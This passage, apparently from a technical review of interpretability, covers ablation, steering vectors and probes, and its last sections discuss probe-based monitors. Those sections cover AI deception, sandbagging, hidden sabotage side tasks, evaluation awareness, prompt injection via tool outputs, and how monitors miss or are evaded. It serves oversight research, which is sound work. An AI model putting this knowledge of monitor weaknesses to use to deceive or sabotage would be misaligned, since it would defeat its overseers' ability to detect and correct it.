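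Every ablation therefore has a dose, although the researcher rarely chooses it. In the earlier example, the component is 6 for a positive label and 4 for a negative one. Replacing it with its mean, 5, gives a dose of 0 for both labels. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −5 on positive inputs, where Δ is −2, and +5 on negative inputs, where Δ is 2, so zeroing makes the component's signal five times as strong on all inputs and also reverses it on the positive half.

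The dose of a mean ablation also varies between prompts in real models. For two of the name movers in GPT-2 small, the median dose was within 0.03 of zero, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other. This happens because the same small error becomes a large dose when a component barely distinguishes two prompts. Resampling from equal numbers of prompts with each answer tends to give a dose near 1 or −1, so it often leaves the signal intact or reverses it. Some of the noise in self-repair may therefore come from the ablation itself.

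#### What the dose experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They set the core to a chosen dose and measured how much each of a set of later directions supported the right answer. To do this, they replaced the direction's activation with its value from the opposite prompt at the same dose and recorded how much support for the right answer disappeared. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

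E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is a direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose support for the answer rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. In the simplified example, B has own = 1 and γ = −2, so its contribution is −1 at a dose of 1 and 0 at a dose of ½.

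Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is linear. A response that jumped abruptly somewhere between the doses would also produce a nonzero slope.

Intermediate doses provide better evidence. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model. Curves fitted the same points with about a sixth of the squared error, though the curvature was slight. Most responses levelled off past −1.

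These results are evidence against a component that switches on at the same dose for every prompt. They are weaker evidence about individual prompts, because each measurement was an average over 478 to 598 pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly. Plotting each pair's response separately would help settle this.

A counterweight can still support the right answer overall. One direction in the Mistral model has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it contributes about +0.22 toward the right answer when the core works normally, and slightly more when the core fails.

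The sample was also narrow. All four models performed the same true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different for other directions.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the idea on a circuit they had not chosen, by varying the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small. Of the ten IOI circuit heads in later layers, seven had a reliable and roughly linear response. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The largest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress the model's leading answer. The other three heads were two backup name movers with no measurable slope and head 11.10, which also works against the right name. The response of head 11.10 was curved,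 but it became almost straight when the researchers controlled the main suppressing head together with the name movers. All ten heads passed under a second way of calculating their contributions.

Constant opposition is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the backup behaviour. But Ahmad and colleagues' intervention preserves any output that a name mover writes on both prompts, which might include a signal that some name has been copied. A backup that responds to the absence of such a signal would stay inactive at every dose between 1 and −1. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

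#### Dividing the repair between mechanisms

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much several sources contribute to compensation on the IOI task. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting loss as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the correct name's lead, and D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the release of known suppressing heads, B is the net change in all other heads and blocks of neurons, and N is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this (R), other components 0.51 (B), and normalisation 0.14 (N).

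Known suppressing heads therefore explain only about a third of the repair. The other 0.51 does not necessarily come from dormant backups, because B would also include any counterweights that Gupta and colleagues had not classified as suppressing heads. Distinguishing dormant backups from unclassified counterweights would require a test at several doses.

Larger models also compensated less. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered about 0.55 logits, so its lead grew slightly, while the model with 12 billion parameters still lost about 0.38. An ablation result from a small model may be a poor guide to a larger one, even when the removed heads do the same job.

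In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than the estimate of around 30% by Rushing and Nanda. The two results are compatible because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping in a signal of similar size may not.

### When patches flip a decision and ablations do not

A component can look vital under patching and dispensable under ablation even if nothing compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why with a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. Each component adds a number cᵢ, and no component responds to changes in the others. The two interventions change the sum by different amounts:

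patching: cᵢ(other prompt) − cᵢ(tested prompt)

ablation: −cᵢ(tested prompt)

Patching depends on how much the component's contribution differs between the prompts, and ablation depends on its level on the tested prompt alone. Neither number limits the other. Suppose two components each contribute −½ on the tested prompt and +1 on the other, and nothing else contributes:

1. The sum is −1 on the tested prompt and +2 on the other, so the model makes opposite decisions.
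2. Patching either component changes its contribution from −½ to +1. The sum becomes +½ and the decision flips.
3. Ablating either component changes its contribution from −½ to 0. The sum becomes −½ and the decision stays the same.
4. Ablating both makes the sum 0, which favours neither decision.

The dose axis gives the same explanation. The average of −½ and 1 is ¼ and their difference is 1½, so ablation has a dose of ⅓ and patching has a dose of −1, which means ablation moves the component only a third as far. The opposite disagreement is also possible, as with the constant unit h3 in the toy network.

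Khemais also found a disagreement between patching and ablation in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching one block of neurons flipped the answer on 85% of 20 test pairs, but when the same block was ablated through its weights, the model still answered 57% of the relevant inputs correctly. The theory can explain this, but so can compensation, since later components in a trained network respond to changes. Anyone who finds such a disagreement should first compare the sizes of the two interventions, and infer compensation only if later components' contributions change.

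### Checks before trusting a small effect

The easiest check is to report both direct and total effects, along with each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. A researcher can then repeat the ablation while holding the components that changed at their normal outputs. If the damage grows, those components were compensating. Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had identified as backups, and the right name's lead fell sharply. Holding the normalisation factor fixed shows how much of the compensation comes from it.

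Joint ablation tests for backups more directly. If two components work independently, removing both should do about as much damage as removing each separately and adding the effects. More damage suggests that each partly covers for the other, as in the OR circuit described earlier. Because there are so many pairs, Gong and colleagues first remove a known group of components, then measure the increase in the effect of ablating each remaining one. This increase separated the known backup heads in GPT-2 small from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examines only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in all tests of individual components in an intact model.

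Joint ablation needs controls because a heavily damaged network may fail in unrelated ways. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that were at similar depths to the name movers and did about as much damage when removed. Removing these groups instead gave an AUROC of only 0.40 for the backup heads, so general damage does not explain the result.

Extra damage from a joint ablation does not prove that a backup was dormant. In the example with A and B, suppose B responds linearly to A. Removing A lowers the total by 1 and removing B raises it by 1, so the separate effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the total by 2. The growth measure would miss B because ablating B changes the total by 1 whether or not A is present, and only the direction differs. Researchers should therefore keep the signs of the effects and test several doses, including some between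 the normal value and complete removal. They should choose doses for each prompt, stay within the natural range, and look at individual prompts as well as the average.

Researchers can also search for a new circuit after removing the first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a search for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers searched again with the same method and found almost nothing that could replace it in any of four models. They note that a backup might still exist if it is spread over many connections, or if it appears only with other data or another search objective.

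What a null result supports depends on these checks:

| Result of the single ablation | Further evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Small total effect | None | The model does not need this component alone on the tested inputs |
| Small total effect, large direct effect | Later components add support that was absent before | The component contributes to the normal answer, but others can replace it |
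| Small total effect, large direct effect | Later components oppose the answer less, in proportion to the dose | Much of the component's contribution is normally cancelled |
| Small total effect, small direct effect | Later contributions, joint ablations and several doses also show little change | There is no sign of use within the range of the tests |

Even the last result needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. Otherwise, the test may have found no significant effect only because it used too few prompts. With a narrow interval, a researcher can report that the model did not measurably rely on the component for this task, under these replacements and joint removals. To claim that the model never uses the component, the researcher would also have to rule out backups the tests did not include and inputs on which the component matters more.

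## Steering: pushing a direction and watching behaviour

Patching can only use values that the model produced on some other input, whereas steering lets the researcher push by any amount along a direction, at every token as the model generates text. This makes steering a practical way to control models as well as a causal test, but a method can control a model successfully without providing much evidence about what causes its behaviour.

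### From a direction to a tested effect

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used an unusually careful procedure to test seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

1. Build the direction. Each training example has a question, an answer that shows the behaviour and an answer that shows its opposite. The direction is the average difference between the activations on the two answers. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).
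2. Choose the layer at which pushes in both directions change the model's preference between such answers most, using a separate set of questions.
3. Try nine strengths, from −2 to +2, and measure both the behaviour and the model's accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
4. Keep the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that stay within a fixed budget for lost accuracy.
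5. Freeze the layer and the strength, then test them on new questions.

The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the limits on side effects carried over less well. When the allowed loss of accuracy was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behavioural and the accuracy test on new data, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. Part of the problem is statistical, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the limit. If steering changes whether the model is right on 3% of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse, the true loss is zero, but the 95% interval still extends to a loss of almost 0.9 points.

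The researcher also needs to know whether any push of similar force would have done the same. A random direction of equal length is the simplest control. A second control repeats the first step with shuffled labels, which gives a direction made from the same activations but without the behaviour. Neither control necessarily disturbs the model as much as the real direction does, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A third control therefore adjusts the strength until the side effect is equal. One measure of the side effect is

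K = average over neutral texts of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much they differ. Raj used all three controls, and the CAA directions moved the behaviours much more than any of them. Some of the frozen settings still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks do not cover, and effects on multiple-choice answers did not always appear when the model wrote freely.

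Comparing steering only with no steering can exaggerate a direction's effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe's direction still changed the measure by +34 and −25 points relative to the random one at the higher strength. But the study used only one random direction, and another might have changed the measure more or raised it instead.

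### What a successful push establishes

Adding a direction that passes these controls changes the behaviour more than comparable pushes do, but the model may still not use that direction when it runs without steering. In the toy network, adding −2 to the constant unit h3 reversed every output, although h3 carries no information about the input. Like a patch, a push can also work through a pathway that is dormant on natural inputs.

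One method in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) pushes activations towards the model's own output weights for a word such as "yoga". This works well because the final layer turns movement in that direction into a higher score for the word. The method's success does not show that the model uses this direction to determine whether to mention yoga when it isn't being steered.

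*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, takes steerability to show whether a model uses a signal for its decisions. It measures how closely steering reproduces what the model would do if the input had really changed. This is stricter than looking for any effect, because a close match rules out pushes that merely disturb the model. However, the toy patch along a disconnected and a dormant direction also gave exactly the same output as a real change of input, so even a perfect match does not prove that the model normally uses the signal.

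A steering result can also mislead researchers about which concept a direction controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about whether an action was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If a direction represents "expected", it should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

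With the original letters, steering raised the target's log-likelihood relative to the alternative's by 4.63 nats more than random directions did. When the researchers rotated all three labels, steering still mostly favoured the old letters on average. The effect on the old letters was about 3 nats, while the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33 for one rotation and −0.97 for the other. Someone who tested only the original letters would have reported a strong effect on the model's social judgement.

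The result was different on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements, where steering followed the answer's meaning more than its letter. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers there but at later layers in the first experiment, where letter-following emerged mainly in the later layers they tested. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the difference. In either case, changing the answer format while keeping the direction fixed is an easy way to check whether steering follows the meaning or the letter.

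### Why the best probe can be a weak push

A direction that separates two classes well has to avoid noise. Let Δμ be the difference between the classes' average activations, and Σ the covariance of the activations within a class, which describes how much they scatter around their average. If both classes are normally distributed with the same Σ, the direction with the highest AUROC is the Fisher discriminant:

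w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

When the coordinates vary independently, the linear discriminant direction divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, so noisy coordinates get little weight. With enough data, a logistic-regression probe approaches the same direction. The mean difference Δμ does not adjust for variance.

Noise matters much less for steering, because the researcher adds the same vector to every activation however much the activations scatter. What matters is whether later layers read the coordinates that the vector changes. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with Δμ = (1, 1) and within-class variances of 1 and 0.1, and later layers read only the first. The discriminant is then (1/1, 1/0.1) = (1, 10). The AUROC of any direction w is

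AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2 wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the discriminant this is Φ(11/√22), or about 0.99. For the mean difference it is Φ(2/√2.2), or about 0.91.

| Direction | Rescaled to length 1 | AUROC | Change in the used coordinate per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | (0.10, 1.00) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.91 | 0.71 |
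| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In this example, directions that detect the class better steer worse. Pushing harder along the discriminant would not help, because moving the first coordinate by 1, the natural difference between the classes, also moves the second by 10, which is about 32 times its standard deviation within a class. A push of Δμ moves both coordinates by 1 and takes the average of one class exactly to the average of the other.

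The result in this example depends on which coordinates the later layers use. If they use only the second, a unit push along the discriminant would move it by 1.00, and a unit push along the mean difference would move it by 0.71. Neither formula uses information about the later layers, so neither can guarantee a good steering vector. The mean difference is a reasonable first choice because it changes each coordinate in proportion to how much the classes naturally differ on it. If the examples are badly matched, those differences include ones unrelated to the concept, such as length.

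### Searching between the two directions

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every coordinate. When λ is small, the result is close to the discriminant. When λ is very large, the differences in variance have little effect and the result is close to the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 1 gives weights in the ratio 1 to 1.8 instead of 1 to 10.

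The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. All directions were compared at the same side effect K, measured on 200 neutral sentences, so that no direction could do better by disturbing the model more. That level of K was roughly the disturbance that the mean difference caused at a tenth of the residual stream's length in Llama and Qwen, and at a hundredth in Gemma.

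In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near the discriminant end, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best further towards the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Directions near the discriminant end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong.

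Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. The exception was an early Llama layer where pushing along the mean difference slightly lowered truthfulness. In 55 of the 59, the two groups of best directions did not overlap, although Sadeghi and Becker's rule allowed them to. The pattern is very consistent, but the 60 cases are not independent, since they come from three models and two concepts.

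Which direction steers best is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the test data had 27% to 56% more effect on the other half than the mean difference did. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and a phrase to complete. When the researchers built the directions from the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. In a similar control for truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 30% more effect than the mean difference in Gemma, mainly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect. Anyone who needs a strong steering vector should therefore test several directions on the prompts they plan to steer.

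### Probes, features and prompts on the same test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many detection and steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

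| Method | AUROC for detecting the concept | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference were equally good detectors, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features by AUROC greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. A direction with a low score may still have had an effect, because a push that fills a text with the concept but ruins its grammar scores zero. The probe's low score means only that none of the tested strengths reliably produced a good text about the concept. Prompting scored best, which matters for controlling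 a model but provides no evidence about any particular direction.

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap with ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess. Their probes had 100% accuracy on test sentences, but getting the model to mention a topic took much larger changes to the activations with probes than with output-weight methods. The comparison favours output-weight methods, because a steered text counted as a success if it contained the topic's word. With very strong pushes, these methods produced texts that repeated "yoga" over and over, so the researchers also rated coherence. At every level of success, prompting gave more coherent text than the interventions.

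The poor results for SAE features may partly reflect bad descriptions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching their activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". The selected features scored close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but below prompting. These labels may be easier to steer towards than AxBench's, since prompting also scored higher with them, and the steering strength was chosen separately for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered for features that affect the output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. Choosing features by what they predict can therefore find features that steer, if the labels are good enough.

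#### AI agents as researchers

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether AI agents can find such features themselves. The benchmark gave ten agents 20 concepts, including Portuguese text and tax filings. For each concept, an agent wrote test sentences, saw which of 131,072 SAE features they activated in Gemma-2-9B, and submitted one feature. The benchmark then scored that feature on texts and prompts the agent had not seen.

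The best agent's features separated texts about the concept from other texts with a score of 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 of features chosen by experts. The score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), so these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.99. On steering, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' 57.8. These scores correspond to rises of about 1.3 and 2.3 points in a 0-to-4 rating of how strongly the text expresses the concept, compared with either no steering or a random direction of equal length, whichever rated higher.

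The agents could measure activations but could not steer the model before they submitted a feature, so they had to predict a causal effect from correlational evidence. Some of the expert features came from a public list of features already known to steer well. The gap between the agents' features and the expert features is therefore weaker evidence about the agents' skill than the headline numbers imply, and stronger evidence that selectivity is a weak predictor of a feature's effect. The steering score also ignores damage to the text. On the property-listings task, the agent Kimi K3 accepted a less selective feature than two other agents did. That feature steered better, but 52.5% of the steered texts degenerated, compared with 32.5% for the more selective feature.

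### When steering does nothing

A steering test often fails because of how it was set up rather than because of the model, and one possible fault is pushing at the wrong layer. Sadeghi and Becker could read truthfulness in Llama almost equally well at layer 10 (AUROC 0.946) and layer 28 (0.937). Pushing along the mean difference raised the margin of the true answer over the best false one by 0.455 nats at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28. The side-effect budgets differed between layers, so the two effects are not exactly comparable, but a researcher who had tested only layer 28 would have concluded that the direction did nothing. A probe at a late layer may read a leftover copy of the information that no later layer uses.

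The strength of the push may also be wrong. A weak push may move the probabilities without changing any answers, while a strong one can damage the text before the concept appears. In the earlier layers that Wu and colleagues tested, the concept rating first rose and then fell as the strength increased.

Averaging the differences between paired examples can produce a poor steering direction even when every example contains a clear signal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that differences pointing in opposite directions cancel. If the difference is (3, 0) for one pair and (−3, 0) for another, the average is zero. Rescaling a nearly zero average to a standard length would mostly amplify noise. Researchers can detect this before steering by checking how closely each difference aligns with the average.

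A fixed push can fail to reveal that a model uses a variable when the variable is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose the model uses y from the earlier example, the product of a and b, which are each +1 or −1. Adding −2 to a reverses the sign of y when a is +1. When a is −1, it becomes −3 and y keeps its sign. On average the push favours neither value of y, although the model uses y on every input. Interventions that depend on the input, such as patching in activations from an example with the opposite y, can still reveal its role.

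Failure to read a direction can also have several explanations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports directions that made models perform a task with more than 90% accuracy, although applying the model's output weights to those directions gave no coherent words. In five of ten such cases, a small neural network could decode the direction. The other five remained unreadable, but because they steered the model so well, this is only weak evidence that they contained nothing to read.

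The remaining explanation is that the direction has no causal role in the behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines errors by medical models that probes can detect but a fixed push does not correct. It also cites work on clinical triage in which hazards could be detected from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98, yet four kinds of intervention failed to use this information. These results are consistent with the model not using the information, but the interventions may also have targeted the wrong layer, or the information may be encoded nonlinearly.

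To tell these apart, the researcher can replace the whole residual stream at the same layer and tokens with its value from an example that shows the other behaviour. If this changes nothing, the researcher is probably testing the wrong layer or tokens. If it changes the behaviour but pushing along the direction does not, at any strength that keeps the text coherent, then either something else at that location carries the effect or the direction matters only in combination with others. To claim that the direction plays no role, the researcher needs a narrow interval around zero for the steering effect at several layers. The researcher also needs a second direction that does steer the same behaviour under the same conditions, to show that the test could have found an effect.

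## Monitoring a deployed model: when prediction is enough

A probe that fails a causal test can still be useful for monitoring. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations, or made-up false statements, in seven models, but steering along the probes' directions didn't correct the answers in any of them. An operator who only wants to hold back doubtful answers could still use such a probe. In every model above 410 million parameters, however, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations about as well or better. The probe's advantage was that it could flag an answer before the model began to write it.

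The argument for judging monitors by prediction alone is that a monitor's job is to flag bad behaviour, not to explain it, and that performance on held-out data measures how well it does that job. If both premises are true, a developer can deploy a probe without knowing whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

The premise about the monitor's job is true whenever the operator would respond to an alarm the same way regardless of the cause. A request for help with a cyberattack should go to a reviewer whether the probe has detected harmful intent or only something that usually accompanies it. Deception is harder because the word refers to something inside the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. The same false sentence can be a lie from one model and a mistake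 from another. A deception monitor still only has to predict, but researchers must establish what the model believes before they can label the test data. Most of the difficulty is therefore in establishing the premise about held-out data.

### Two probes on the same model

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using data that contained no deception. Both examples in each pair have the same true statement as the reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal, but the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations on this statement at layer 22 of 80, leaving out the last five tokens so that the remaining text could still have ended truthfully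 or falsely. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's output over all the tokens in the response.

They then tested the probe on responses that the model wrote itself in four quite different situations:

| Situation | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
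| Answering a manager who asks about that trade | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Following an instruction to fail questions on dangerous science | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

To use the probe as a monitor, they set its threshold so that only 1% of responses to ordinary requests, from the Alpaca dataset, exceeded it. The probe then caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. It transferred well from such artificial training data, but its recall was fragile. At the same false-positive rate, a probe two layers later caught almost none of the deception about insider trading, although it still separated honest from deceptive responses fairly well. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. When they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%.

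The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to ordinary requests. Honest responses in the deception scenarios often exceeded the threshold too. In one, an employee character admits he exaggerated his role in a project, and the probe scored this confession as high as the most suspicious ordinary responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe partly detects that a scenario involves deception, and they say it does not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

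Another probe on the same model suggests a further problem. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. The researchers paired questions such as whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. On a separate benchmark of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A probe trained on "yes" and "no" without the question scored 0.682, and a classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584. The best probe from each of the six training sets scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The probe scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose among 80 layers. The main results also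 give no recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so they are of little use for judging how the probe would work as an alarm.

When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to tests of deception, it classified as tests 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those that tell the model to fail questions, and 81% of the role-playing ones. It classified most of the Alpaca prompts as real use. A probe that detected only whether a prompt resembled a test could therefore have separated Apollo's deceptive responses from its ordinary ones. It would have had more difficulty separating honest from deceptive responses to the same scenario, so the AUROCs in the table are better evidence of detecting deception than the recall of 95% to 99%.

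### How many alarms are true

Suppose that a monitor has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that one response in 10,000 is bad. Such a low rate is realistic. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by its model Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A million responses would then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 99. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are true. In general,

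share of alarms that are true = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and b the share of responses that are bad. Perfect recall would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such strict thresholds because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. If the scores of good and bad cases are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall can be even lower when real scores don't fit these assumptions. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, which would give a recall of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate under the same assumptions. The probe caught 19% of cases at that rate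 and 57% at a 2% rate.

Agents also give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% rate per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) therefore argues for counting errors per task. Gao tested whether probes could predict that an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attack succeeded. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AUROC counts single attempts and each task combined up to ten, but an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have expected the alarm to work.

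It is acceptable for most of a monitor's alarms to be false if checking them takes little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic for dangerous requests and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. If nearly all the flagged exchanges were harmless, the second stage cleared about 99% of them. The system increases computation by roughly 1%.

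### Probes in production and on newer models

Google has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly probes can fail when real traffic differs from the training data. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones. Averaging dilutes the evidence. If 100 tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still −0.999. One probe that used the highest token score instead caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

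Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds, because real attacks are rare. Passing the probe's least certain 8% of cases to a language model gave a lower error than using either alone. Deliberate evasion remains a problem, since the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

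Hollinsworth and colleagues have the strongest recent results on deception. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such sabotage, the best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. A small difference in AUROC can come with a large difference in recall. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold using the test episodes, so performance on new episodes may be lower. More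 training data kept improving the probes, up to the largest amount they tried.

As of late 2026, probes for misuse work in production as part of larger systems, and probes for deception can beat text monitors in staged tests. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* gives a reason for this difference. Reviewers can judge from the text whether someone asked for help with a weapon, so a tester's request is a fair example of a real one, but they often cannot tell from the text whether a model is deceiving them. Developers who use a deception probe without understanding the model will therefore still need that understanding to validate the probe.

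### Where held-out data fall short

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples or from another staged test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that lies because it was prompted to may differ internally from one that lies for its own ends. Detector performance already varies greatly between staged tests. Cooney and colleagues cite the Liars' Bench benchmark, on which detectors like Apollo's performed close to chance in many settings.

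Deception may not be a single property either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with one universal probe and by 0.108 with a probe matched to each type of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the larger gain is an upper estimate, but in their synthetic experiments it seemed achievable when the type was known in advance. They advise developers to identify the types of deception they are worried about and choose probes for those.

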